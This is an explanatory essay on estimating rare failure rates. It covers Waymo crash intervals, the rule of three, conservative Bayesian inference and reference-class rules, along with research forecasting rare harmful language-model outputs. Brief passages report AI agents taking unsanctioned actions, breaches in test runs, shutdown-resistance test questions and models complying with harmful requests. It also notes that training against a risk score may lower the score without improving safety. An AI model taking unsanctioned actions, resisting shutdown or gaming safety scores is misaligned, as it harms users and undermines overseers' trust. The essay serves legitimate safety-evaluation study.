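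Approximate formulas work badly at counts this low. The usual normal approximation, *k* ± 1.96√*k*, gives an interval of −0.8 to 4.8 for Austin's two crashes. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes the use of the normal distribution in three well-known calculations of how far driverless cars must be tested. Teoh and colleagues' intervals for individual crash types match a better approximation, which multiplies and divides the rate ratio by exp(1.96/√*k*). For the single Waymo crash involving a pedestrian, they report a ratio of 0.24 with an interval of 0.03 to 1.69, while the exact method gives roughly 0.006 to 1.3. Their formula fails when *k* is zero because it divides by √*k*, and the study gives no interval for fatal crashes, where its figure is zero.

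When exposure consists of separate trials, such as test runs, the binomial distribution replaces the Poisson. The resulting interval is called Clopper-Pearson, and its ends *p* solve the same two conditions for *k* failures in *n* trials:

- upper end: Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025
- lower end: Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* trials out of *n*. The UK AI Security Institute reported 10 unsanctioned actions in 122 agent runs, which gives an interval of 4.0% to 14.6%.

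Waymo uses the exact Poisson interval for its crash rates and Clopper-Pearson, a binomial method, for its percentage reductions. Clopper-Pearson accounts for the uncertainty in both the Waymo and human crash counts. Suppose Waymo drives *m* miles and people drive *M*, and let *r* be the ratio of Waymo's true crash rate to the human rate. Each crash in the combined total has probability *rm* ÷ (*rm* + *M*) of being Waymo's, so a Clopper-Pearson interval for that probability can be converted into an interval for *r*. In Austin, the human count of 32,843 is so large that dividing the Poisson interval for Waymo's rate by the human rate gives almost the same result.

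All of these intervals cover only the luck of the count, not errors in deciding which crashes to include or how far people drove.

### The rule of three

A class with no failures has a rate of zero and a lower limit of zero, so the only open question is how high the true rate could be. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this 5%:

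(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives the *rule of three*, *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A model that gives no dangerous answers to 300 prompts may still give them to 1% of such prompts. At a million prompts a day, that would be 10,000 dangerous answers.

This one-sided bound puts the whole 5% risk of error at the top. A two-sided 95% interval puts 2.5% at each end, so its upper end is about 3.7/*n* when the count is zero, or 1.2% for 300 prompts. The difference is usually unimportant, but for Waymo's serious injuries in Austin it determines whether the bound falls above or below the human benchmark.

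Waymo's hub reports a 100% reduction in crashes involving serious injury or death in three cities up to June 2026. The table applies the rule to each city, and all rates are per million miles. The third column shows how many of these crashes human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance, and the fourth shows the probability that they would have none.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Expected at human rate | Probability of zero at human rate | One-sided upper bound | Two-sided upper bound | Human benchmark |
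|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.098 | 10.1 | 0.004% | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.064 | 3.6 | 2.8% | 0.14 | 0.175 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.624 | 1.9 | 15% | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.22 |

The zero in Los Angeles is strong evidence that Waymo's cars seriously injure people less often than human drivers do. The zero in Atlanta is weak evidence, because average human drivers would have had a 15% chance of the same record. In Austin the one-sided bound is below the human benchmark and the two-sided bound is just above it, so an analyst could truthfully report either that Waymo beats human drivers there with 95% confidence or that the 95% interval includes the human rate. She should choose the type of bound before seeing the data. It is more informative to report that average human drivers would have had a 2.8% chance of the same record in Austin, although this figure ignores the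 uncertainty in the human benchmark.

The zero injuries in Austin from the smaller IIHS data set are even weaker evidence. Over 0.555 million miles, the one-sided upper bound is 5.4 injury crashes per million miles, almost four times the human rate.

The whole fleet is a broader reference class for serious injuries. According to Waymo's hub, the fleet had 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94.82%, which implies three crashes where people would have had 58. Three crashes in 271.3 million miles give an interval of 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles. At the fleet's rate, Austin's miles would produce 0.23 serious crashes on average, with a 79% chance of none. Austin's record is consistent with the fleet's rate, but the upper limit from Austin alone is more than five times the fleet's.

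### A single figure for a zero

Sometimes a report needs a best estimate as well as an upper bound. Zero is the maximum-likelihood estimate for Austin, meaning the rate that makes the observed record most probable. Bayesian methods avoid the zero by starting with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible rates before seeing the data. A convenient family of priors gives a rate λ a weight proportional to λ^(*a*−1). After *k* failures in *m* miles, the mean of the updated distribution is

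(*k* + *a*) ÷ *m*

Setting *a* = 1 gives the uniform prior, which weights all rates equally. Setting *a* = ½ gives the Jeffreys prior, which comes from a rule that leads to the same conclusions whether one measures crashes per mile or its logarithm. For serious injuries in Austin, the estimate is 0.047 per million miles with the uniform prior and 0.024 with the Jeffreys prior. The maximum-likelihood estimate of zero is the limit as *a* approaches zero.

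The choice of prior also affects the upper bound. The rate is below 0.14 with 95% probability under the uniform prior, which matches the bound from the rule of three, and below 0.09 under the Jeffreys prior. The probability that Waymo's rate is above the human benchmark of 0.17 is 2.8% under the uniform prior and 0.7% under the Jeffreys prior.

With 64 crashes, the choice hardly matters, since the three estimates are 1.28, 1.29 and 1.30 per million miles. With zero crashes, more driving lowers both Bayesian estimates, but the uniform one stays twice the Jeffreys one because the numerator comes entirely from the prior, which adds one crash if uniform and half a crash if Jeffreys. A report that gives 0.024 or 0.047 should therefore name the prior. Neither default uses any knowledge of driving, unlike the priors built from other classes that a later section describes.

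### How much exposure a claim needs

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below *p* takes about 3/*p* units of exposure without a failure.

Kalra and Paddock made the best-known calculation of this kind in 2016 for RAND, an American research organisation. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died on the roads, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, according to a passage from the report quoted in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith, 2018). Reported injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough.

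Waymo's 271.3 million miles nearly equal Kalra and Paddock's figure, but that figure assumes no fatalities. One fatality raises the requirement to 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million.

Showing that a car is *better* than human drivers takes far more driving when the improvement is small. Kalra and Paddock estimated that it would take about 5 billion miles for a car that is 20% better. Over that distance, human drivers would be expected to cause 54 deaths and the better car 43. The standard deviation of the car's count is about 6.6, the square root of 43. A one-sided 95% test requires a gap of 1.645 times that, or about 11 deaths, which matches the expected gap. But a car that is truly 20% better would pass this test only about half the time, because its observed count is about as likely to be above 43 as below it.

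These distances depend on the failure rate one wants to rule out. Zhao and colleagues mention a possible target of one fatal event per 10 billion miles for driverless cars. Verifying it by driving alone would take 30 billion miles without a fatal event, about 110 times the distance in Waymo's record. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) traces this difficulty to earlier work on safety-critical software by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who argued that some systems need such high reliability that no feasible amount of failure-free testing could establish it, so assessors must combine testing with other evidence.

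The calculation has other limits. In the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), the safety engineer Phil Koopman called the RAND paper dated and pointed to later work on threats to the validity of such arguments. One threat is that the fleet, its software and its roads all change during the years it takes to collect the miles.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor can use the prior to include other evidence, but she rarely knows enough to specify a complete prior distribution. She might be able to defend a statement such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is below ε" without being able to say how her belief is spread above or below ε. If she fills in those details with a convenient distribution, she adds assumptions that can determine the estimate when the data contain no failures.

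*Conservative Bayesian inference* uses only the partial statement. It considers every prior distribution consistent with it and reports the result from the least favourable one. Zhao and colleagues derive this worst case for a car with an unknown failure rate per mile. Let θ be the assessor's prior confidence that the rate is at or below an engineering target ε, and let *p* be the larger rate that she wants to rule out. After *n* failure-free miles, the worst prior puts a probability of θ exactly at ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above *p*. That gives the claim "the rate is below *p*" a probability of at least

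θe^(−ε*n*) ÷ [θe^(−ε*n*) + (1 − θ)e^(−*pn*)]

The least favourable place for the remaining doubt is just above *p*, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest kind to expose with failure-free miles. Setting the expression equal to a required confidence *c* and solving for the distance gives

*n* = ln[(1 − θ)*c* ÷ θ(1 − *c*)] ÷ (*p* − ε)

This example uses RAND's human fatality rate for *p*, a target 100 times lower for ε and a required confidence of 95%. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the target is met needs 69 million failure-free miles, compared with 275 million under the classical calculation. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) gives the same two figures. The requirement rises to 273 million miles with 50% prior confidence and 476 million with 10%. The method can therefore require either more or less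 testing than the classical calculation.

The official can apply the same formula to Austin's record of zero serious injuries in 21 million miles. Suppose the target is a tenth of the human benchmark. If she began with 90% confidence that Waymo had met it, the record would raise her confidence that the cars beat human drivers to at least 99.6%. Starting from 50% would take her to 96%, and starting from 10% only to 74%. The record is informative, but the result still depends on her starting confidence.

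This makes the estimate depend heavily on θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest deriving θ from the fraction of similar past systems that passed similar checks and turned out to be free of safety faults. This is a base rate from a reference class, and someone has to decide which systems count as similar. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that conservative Bayesian inference could reduce testing to a feasible level when prior confidence is fairly high. For a new kind of AI system with few predecessors, it is hard to see where that confidence would come from.

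Zhao and colleagues show that a prior that is conservative for one question may be optimistic for another. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) works out the worst case for a different quantity, the probability that software will run without failure in future. That probability is closer to the official's question about the next mile than the probability that the underlying rate is below some limit.

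### Clustered runs

The formulas so far treat every mile or run as an independent trial, but test prompts often aren't independent. Suppose a test set of 300 prompts has ten small variations of each of 30 templates. If a model handles one variation safely, it will probably handle the other nine safely too, so the 300 results contain less information than results from 300 unrelated prompts would.

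A formula from survey statistics gives a rough correction. With clusters of *b* trials and a correlation ρ between results in the same cluster, the effective sample is

*n* ÷ [1 + (*b* − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0.5, the 300 prompts are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, and the upper bound from the rule of three rises from 1% to 5.5%. If every variation always gives the same result as its template, the effective sample is 30 and the bound is 10%. ρ can't be estimated from a test with no failures, since 300 safe answers look the same whether they are correlated or not. The assessor has to take the correlation from other tests or assume a cautious value.

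Even small correlations between tests can matter when a claim depends on a long record without failures. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako (2022) warns that ignoring the slightest correlation can, in the worst case, produce dangerously optimistic claims, and extends conservative Bayesian inference to tests that may be correlated.

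When failures occur in clusters, calculating the interval from the number of clusters is safer. For Anthropic's 141,006 test runs, treating the six runs with a breach as independent gives an interval of 0.0016% to 0.0093%. Counting the three incidents instead gives 0.0004% to 0.0062%, so the upper end is 14 times the lower end instead of 6 times. The second interval is for the rate of incidents. Estimating the rate of affected runs requires multiplying it by the typical number of runs per incident, which is itself uncertain with only three incidents.

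The Hugging Face attack shows how much the independent calculation can overstate precision. Adding the attack's roughly 700 agents to Anthropic's six runs gives 706 failures, with an exact Poisson interval of 655 to 760, or about ±7%. But the data contain only four incidents, for which the interval is 1.1 to 10.2.

### Changing versions

Software updates also reduce the usable exposure. Waymo's system changed over its 21 million miles in Austin. If the current version had driven a third of them, counting only those 7 million miles would raise the one-sided bound for serious injuries from 0.14 to 0.43 per million miles, two and a half times the human benchmark. Counting all 21 million assumes that no update made the cars more dangerous.

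Zhao and colleagues describe a case where the second assumption might be reasonable. Engineers may be able to verify a simple safety subsystem separately, such as one that brings the car to a controlled stop, and leave it unchanged while the learned software changes. If that subsystem determines most of the risk, a constant failure rate is a fair first approximation. For a major update, they instead use a joint prior over the old and new rates. The assessor states how confident she is that the new version is no worse than the old one, and that confidence determines how much the old miles count.

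Extrapolating a trend from past failures is riskier. Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety decisions on trends in how often human drivers had to take over from self-driving cars. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes that reliability may not improve steadily, so each version needs some road testing of its own. The same reasoning applies to a language model, because its developer can retrain it between the safety test and the release.

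### Forecasting failures beyond the test set

Pass/fail results reveal little about a failure too rare to appear in testing. If 1,000 prompts produce no failures, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound at about 3,000 failures per million prompts. Learning more requires a measurement that distinguishes near misses from comfortable passes.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a language model can answer the same query differently each time. Every query therefore has an *elicitation probability*, the probability that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that produced one safe answer may have an elicitation probability of one in a million or one in ten. Researchers can estimate this probability by sampling many answers. When the behaviour is a specific piece of text, they can instead calculate it from the probabilities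 the model assigns to each word.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests, without any special tricks. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer to each. When 10,000 answers were sampled per request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The risk from a model depends on how many times someone can ask, so the rate has to specify the number of attempts.

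Jones and colleagues then asked how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of queries increases. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. A test with 1,000 queries can estimate *Q*(1,000), but assessing a deployment with a million queries requires an estimate of *Q*(1,000,000). Their method has four steps.

1. Convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which increases with *p*.
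2. Take the ten highest scores in the test and estimate how rare each one is. The highest of 1,000 scores, for example, is roughly a one-in-1,000 score.
3. Fit a straight line, ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, where *S* is the fraction of queries with a score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to one in *n*, which gives a score of −(ln *n* + *b*) ÷ *a*, and convert that score back into a probability.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel, the logarithm of the fraction of values above a high threshold falls almost linearly as the threshold rises. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, and tested the choice empirically.

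Suppose, for illustration, that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.001%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. Between these two points, −ln *p* falls from 11.5 to 6.9, so it is multiplied by 0.6. On a straight line, it is multiplied by 0.6 again for every further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is then 1.6% for the worst query in 10,000, 8% for the worst in 100,000 and 22% for the worst in a million. A test of 1,000 queries might therefore produce no failures, even though its scores would suggest that some query in a deployment of a million will fail more than a fifth of the time.

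The same tail can answer several questions. Besides the worst query, Jones and colleagues forecast the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, and the *aggregate risk*, which is the probability of at least one failure when each of *n* queries gets one answer:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*)

The aggregate risk can be high even when every individual elicitation probability is low. To get a base rate per message, an assessor needs the average of these probabilities, not the largest.

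### How accurate the forecasts were

The main test gave four Claude models up to 100,000 queries on each of 19 chemical and biological topics, which another model had written to extract harmful information. The researchers used as few as 100 queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000, an extrapolation of up to almost three orders of magnitude. Their method fitted a line to the top ten scores, and for comparison they also fitted a log-normal distribution to all the scores.

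| Quantity forecast in the misuse tests | Average error, top-ten line | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Fraction of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in orders of magnitude, so 1.7 means the forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 50. Yet 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, so the other 28% must include some very large misses. Among forecasts extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were that close. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal's. This difference matters because a low forecast gives false reassurance.

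The other experiments had smaller errors. Jones and colleagues repeatedly sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to measure whether it gave useful instructions. The average error for the worst query was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 when they assumed that deployment would be no worse than the worst test query. They also wrote roughly 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about actions such as resisting a shutdown. The average error was 0.06, though a multiple-choice answer may be a poor guide to what a model does when it has real tools.

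Jones and colleagues validated the forecasts only at sizes where they could check the answer. They suggest that forecasting for billions of queries requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. That seems optimistic, because the number of extra queries matters less than whether they include new kinds of query. The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but people trying to misuse a model adapt to what works.

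### When the line fails

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, separate the errors in this forecast by cause. Noise from the ten top scores tends to make the forecast too high. The fit treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event, but on a logarithmic scale the highest score is on average rarer than that, so the fitted line rises too fast. Curvature also causes error. The forecast is too low if the true tail is heavier than the fitted line implies, and too high if it is lighter.

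The most dangerous error arises when deployment contains a rare kind of query that the test set lacks. In one experiment, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The line can then fit the ordinary prompts perfectly and still miss the worst case. The attacks are a narrow reference class with its own failure rate, and a sample from the broad class gives no sign of them until it is large enough to include one.

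The same problem occurred with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts that a filter had marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude. In the original misuse tests, only 34% of forecasts were too low, but one model had generated all the queries for each topic from a single instruction, so they were probably more alike than real ones.

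Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to fine-tune the model until its worst failures fall near the line. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where the model had to protect a password. A gentler version of the training reduced it by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts. They tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading systems. They also warn that training a model against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer, so its developer needs tests that played no part in the training.

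Other work from 2026 tries to measure rare failures directly instead of extrapolating to them. Angell and colleagues sample from an altered model that fails more often, then reweight each answer to correct for how much more likely the alteration made it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. But they found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift a query's failure probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to the next user's version. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where ordinary sampling is infeasible, and proposes a scoring method for comparing estimates of them.

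*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, if a tenth of prompts produce a bad output, a tenth of those produce a worse one, and a tenth of those produce a failure, the failure rate is one in 1,000. The paper's program repeatedly keeps roughly the most severe tenth of its prompts and explores variations of them, then multiplies the fractions together. With as few as 200 queries, it estimated how often models produced extremely long answers.

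The resulting probabilities differed substantially between models, and between prompt distributions for the same model. Eshra and colleagues built those distributions by turning random numbers into strings of words, and they describe their results as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence". The prompt distribution is the reference class here. Better sampling can give a very precise estimate of the failure rate within that class, but someone still has to decide whether real users' prompts belong to it.

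## Rules for choosing one class

Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several rules for choosing which rate to use once every candidate class has a rate and an interval. All of them favour classes that resemble the case at hand, and they differ mainly over how much data to give up for a closer resemblance. The IIHS rate ratios are a good test of these rules. Waymo's crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate over all four cities (interval 0.25 to 0.40), 0.65 times in San Francisco (0.42 to 0.96) and 1.04 times in Austin (0.13 to 3.7).

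### The narrowest class with adequate statistics

Reichenbach's rule was to take the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. Loui illustrates it with baseball in *Computing Reference Classes* (2013, first presented in 1986). Someone wants to know whether the New York Mets will win their next game, which is at home, with Dwight Gooden pitching and Keith Hernandez batting. Statistics exist for home games and for home games with Gooden pitching, but none involve Hernandez. The rule therefore selects home games with Gooden pitching.

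Without the condition about statistics, the rule would be useless, because the narrowest class always contains only the case itself. An American court came close to using such a class in the case of Charles Shonubi, which Buchholz (2023) describes in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*. Officers caught Shonubi at a New York airport in 1991 with 427.7 grams of heroin. He had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips, and his sentence depended on the total amount. The trial court first multiplied 427.7 grams by eight, but that judgment was overturned because the estimate lacked "specific evidence". The next estimate used 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport over the same period. Critics asked why the class should not have been all smugglers at that airport, or Nigerian smugglers at any airport.

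Reichenbach did not explain what makes statistics reliable. Hájek doubted that reliability could be defined as having a large enough sample, and suspected that what counts as reliable depends on the context. Buchholz partly disagrees, since sample size is clearly a large part of reliability, and proposes that information is reliable to the extent that it leads to accurate predictions.

Any fixed standard of precision takes a lot of data to meet when failures are rare. Suppose an analyst accepts a class only if the upper end of its 95% interval is at most twice the lower end. The class then needs about 35 failures, however rare the failure is. At Waymo's overall rate, 35 crashes take 27 million miles. None of the four cities would qualify, though Phoenix comes close with 31 crashes. If Waymo halved its crash rate, the requirement would rise to 55 million miles, so the rule selects broader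 classes as a system becomes safer.

A minimum number of failures can also exclude good evidence. Waymo's record of no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles would fail any such minimum, yet it is adequate for showing that the cars do better than human drivers there. An insurer might need to know whether Waymo's rate is 0.01 or 0.04 per million miles, and the record isn't adequate for that. Whether evidence is adequate therefore depends on the decision. Unless the decision is specified, two careful people could follow Reichenbach's rule for Austin and arrive at 1.04 and 0.32, depending on whether they thought two crashes were enough.

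### The broadest class that nothing relevant divides

In 1971 the philosopher Wesley Salmon approached the choice from the other end. He called a feature *C* relevant to an outcome *F* within a class *A* when

P(*F* | *A*, *C*) ≠ P(*F* | *A*)

An analyst using Salmon's rule starts with the broadest class and divides it by every feature known to be relevant. She doesn't divide it by irrelevant features, because that discards data for no benefit. Wet roads probably change a car's chance of crashing, so she would separate miles driven on wet roads from those driven on dry ones, but she wouldn't separate them by the colour of the car's seats. The final class is *homogeneous*, meaning that no relevant feature divides it further. Salmon distinguished a class that is homogeneous as far as anyone knows from one that is actually homogeneous.

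Whether to separate Waymo's crash data by city depends on the quantity being estimated. Waymo's crash rates per million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles were 1.10, 1.56 and 1.16. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce differences this large about 40% of the time, so an analyst forecasting crashes per mile would keep the three cities together. The ratios of Waymo's rate to the human rate were 0.24, 0.65 and 0.29. If the true ratios were equal and we take the human rates as exact, chance would produce differences this large less than 0.1% of the time. An analyst comparing Waymo with human drivers would therefore separate the cities.

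The rule works badly when data are sparse, because a relevant feature may not show up in the data. Waymo's overall rate predicts 0.7 crashes for Austin, and Austin would need at least three to pass a one-sided 5% test for a higher rate. If Austin's true rate were three times the overall one, Waymo would still have only a 36% chance of having three or more crashes there. An analyst would probably miss the threefold difference and call the class homogeneous.

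Sparse data can also leave more than one homogeneous class to choose from. Austin's two crashes are compatible with both Phoenix's rate ratio, which predicts 0.5 crashes in Austin, and San Francisco's, which predicts 1.3. An analyst could pool Austin with Phoenix and get a ratio of 0.25, or with San Francisco and get 0.67, but could not pool all three because Phoenix and San Francisco clearly differ.

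Testing many features can lead to the opposite error, which is treating an irrelevant feature as relevant. If someone tests 20 irrelevant features at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look relevant. A later section covers statistical model selection, which is meant to control both errors.

Buchholz argues that deep neural networks, the kind of model behind current AI systems, can sometimes avoid the trade-off between narrow classes and reliable data. Given many observations with many features each, some of these networks fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well, which is like using a very narrow class without losing reliability. But the argument relies on large data sets and on new cases coming from the same distribution as the old ones. Although Waymo's cars record a lot about every mile, the IIHS data contain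 only 64 crashes from which a network could learn what precedes a crash.

### Kyburg's rules

The philosopher Henry Kyburg tried to specify exactly when one statistic should replace another. *Evidential Probability* (Kyburg and Teng, 2009) summarises his idea as requiring that probabilities reflect frequencies in the world and that everything we know about an event determine its probability. *Epistemological Relevance and Statistical Knowledge* (Kyburg, 2013) gives three principles for setting aside a statistic that conflicts with a better one.

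- The *subset principle*, usually called specificity, prefers the narrower of two classes when one contains the other. Suppose half the balls in a room are black, but ball 18 is in an urn where 80% are black. The probability that it is black is 80%.
- The *Bayesian principle*, often called richness, prefers statistics that take account of how the case arose. Suppose the room has 100 balls, 50 of them black. Nine urns each hold four black balls and one white, and a tenth holds the other 55 balls, of which 14 are black. If someone picks an urn at random and then a ball from it, the probability of black is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 14/55, or about 75%, even though only half the balls are black.
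- The *supersample principle* prefers a whole sample to part of it. Someone estimating Waymo's crash rate in Austin should not use only the miles driven in December when she has the whole year.

The Bayesian principle matters when an inspection doesn't sample cases in proportion to exposure. If an inspector chooses one of Waymo's four cities at random and then rides a random mile there, the crash rate to use is the unweighted average of the four city rates, 1.86 per million miles. For a mile chosen at random from the whole fleet's driving, the rate is 1.28.

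*Semantics for Probabilistic Inference* (2013) argues for specificity by counting all the ways the world could be, given what we know. Learning that the case belongs to a narrower class rules out some of these possibilities, and the share of the rest in which the case has the property lies within the narrower class's interval.

Kyburg's principles need a definition of conflict because real statistics are usually intervals. Two intervals conflict when neither contains the other, even if they partly overlap. If one contains the other, Kyburg uses the shorter one unless a third statistic defeats it. In Loui's summary for nested classes, the narrower class is better unless its interval contains the broader class's interval.

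*From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) gives an example that shows the reason for the exception. In it, between 70% and 80% of birds chirp, and between 0% and 99% of magpies do. Specificity alone would put the chance that a magpie called Tweety chirps between 0% and 99%, which is nearly useless. Nothing in the magpie statistics suggests that magpies differ from other birds, so Kyburg's rule uses the 70% to 80% range for birds.

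As with the magpies, Austin's interval of 0.13 to 3.7 contains the pooled interval of 0.25 to 0.40, so the rule gives Austin the pooled interval. San Francisco's interval of 0.42 to 0.96 lies entirely above the pooled one, so the two conflict, and the rule uses the city's own interval because the city is the more specific class. Phoenix, at 0.16 to 0.34, also keeps its own interval, while Los Angeles, at 0.11 to 0.63, gets the pooled one. These results seem sensible, because the rule uses a city's record when it shows a difference from the whole fleet and the fleet's record when it doesn't.

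The rule switches abruptly between the two. With a third crash in Austin, the city's interval would have been 0.32 to 4.5 and the pooled interval 0.25 to 0.41. Neither contains the other, so the rule would have used the more specific class, Austin. That one crash would have raised the city's central figure from 0.32 to 1.55, almost fivefold. A record of no crashes over this distance could not have lowered the figure, because Austin's interval would still have contained the pooled one.

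The confidence level can cause the same jump. With 80% intervals, Austin's interval runs from about 0.28 to 2.8 and the pooled one from about 0.27 to 0.37. The pooled interval now starts just below Austin's, so neither contains the other. They therefore conflict, and the rule selects Austin's. An analyst could change the answer for Austin from "well below the human rate" to "anywhere from about a quarter of it to almost three times it" by choosing a different conventional level. Kyburg's principles don't settle which level to use, because they start from general knowledge about frequencies, and inferring that knowledge from two crashes is a separate step.

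### Defences of narrow classes

Few people who recommended narrow classes explained why. The philosopher John Pollock called the preference "a kind of" requirement to use all the evidence. Paul Thorn, in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, thinks this may be true but isn't enough to justify the preference. Suppose 60% of a broad class and 90% of a narrow one have some property, and a case belongs to both. Using all the evidence means taking both figures into account, but the final probability need not be 90%, because it depends on how one weighed such evidence in advance.

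Thorn's own defence is based on accuracy. He considers policies that give the same probability to any two cases they don't distinguish, and scores them with a *proper scoring rule*, under which a forecaster expects to score best by reporting what she believes. One such rule adds up the squared differences between each probability and the outcome, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0, and lower totals are better.

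Suppose a language model fails on 9 of 900 ordinary prompts and 11 of 100 medical ones. Giving every prompt the overall rate of 2% produces a total squared error of 19.6. Giving ordinary prompts 1% and medical prompts 11% reduces the total to 18.7, with the error falling from 9.00 to 8.91 for ordinary prompts and from 10.6 to 9.8 for medical ones. Thorn proves the general result: if a forecaster knows the frequency in every narrowest class she can distinguish, no policy that assigns probabilities by class can beat using those frequencies, whichever proper scoring rule she uses and whichever of these classes she cares about.

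The proof assumes that she knows the true frequencies, but for rare failures she has only samples. If Austin's true crash rate were 1.28 per million miles, an estimate from 0.555 million miles would typically be off by about 1.5. The narrow class, Austin's own record, has a lower average squared error than the pooled figure only if Austin's true rate is below about 0.4 or above about 3.9, which is roughly a third of the average or three times it.

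Thorn has a method for cases where knowledge of the narrow class is imprecise. He imagines a company of 100 soldiers, of whom 25 are non-commissioned officers (NCOs). Bill belongs to the ten-person command unit, and either 20% or 30% of that unit are NCOs. Thorn counts all the ways of choosing ten soldiers from the company that produce one of these two shares. About 51.5% of them have two NCOs and 48.5% have three. The probability that Bill is an NCO is then

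0.515 × 0.2 + 0.485 × 0.3 ≈ 0.2485

If nobody knew anything about the command unit, the same counting would give 25%, the average share over all groups of ten. The broad class's frequency is therefore the estimate for the narrow class until there is evidence against it. Pollock also accepted inferring a narrow class's frequency from a broad class's, but he treated the inference as basic, whereas Thorn derives it.

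Thorn's method treats the narrow class as a random draw from the broad one. Cities aren't random collections of miles, as the rate ratios for the three larger cities show. San Francisco's interval runs from 0.42 to 0.96. Large random groups of Waymo miles would nearly all have rate ratios close to 0.32, so almost all the groups within that interval would be just above 0.42. If the analyst treats the interval as firm limits, the method therefore gives about 0.42, even though the estimate from the city's 25 crashes is 0.65. Using only the limits discards the information about which values between them fit the crashes best.

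Christian Wallmann, who in 2017 defended narrow classes on grounds of accuracy, as Thorn did, proposed a Bayesian method that keeps information from the broad class. That information provides a prior distribution for the narrow class's frequency, which data from the narrow class then update. The estimate changes gradually as crashes accumulate, without the sudden jump in Kyburg's rule. The method blends the two classes instead of choosing one, and the answer depends on how closely the prior ties them together.

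### Gerrymandered classes

So far the narrow classes have been natural ones, such as a city or a type of prompt, but Bacchus and colleagues show that specificity can mislead if any set of cases can serve as a class. Eric has jaundice, and 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, so the probability that Eric has it seems to be 80%. But Eric also belongs to the class of all jaundiced patients *without* hepatitis, plus Eric. This class is narrower and has excellent statistics, with a hepatitis rate of almost zero, so specificity would give Eric a probability near zero. Someone can construct a class like this for almost any case.

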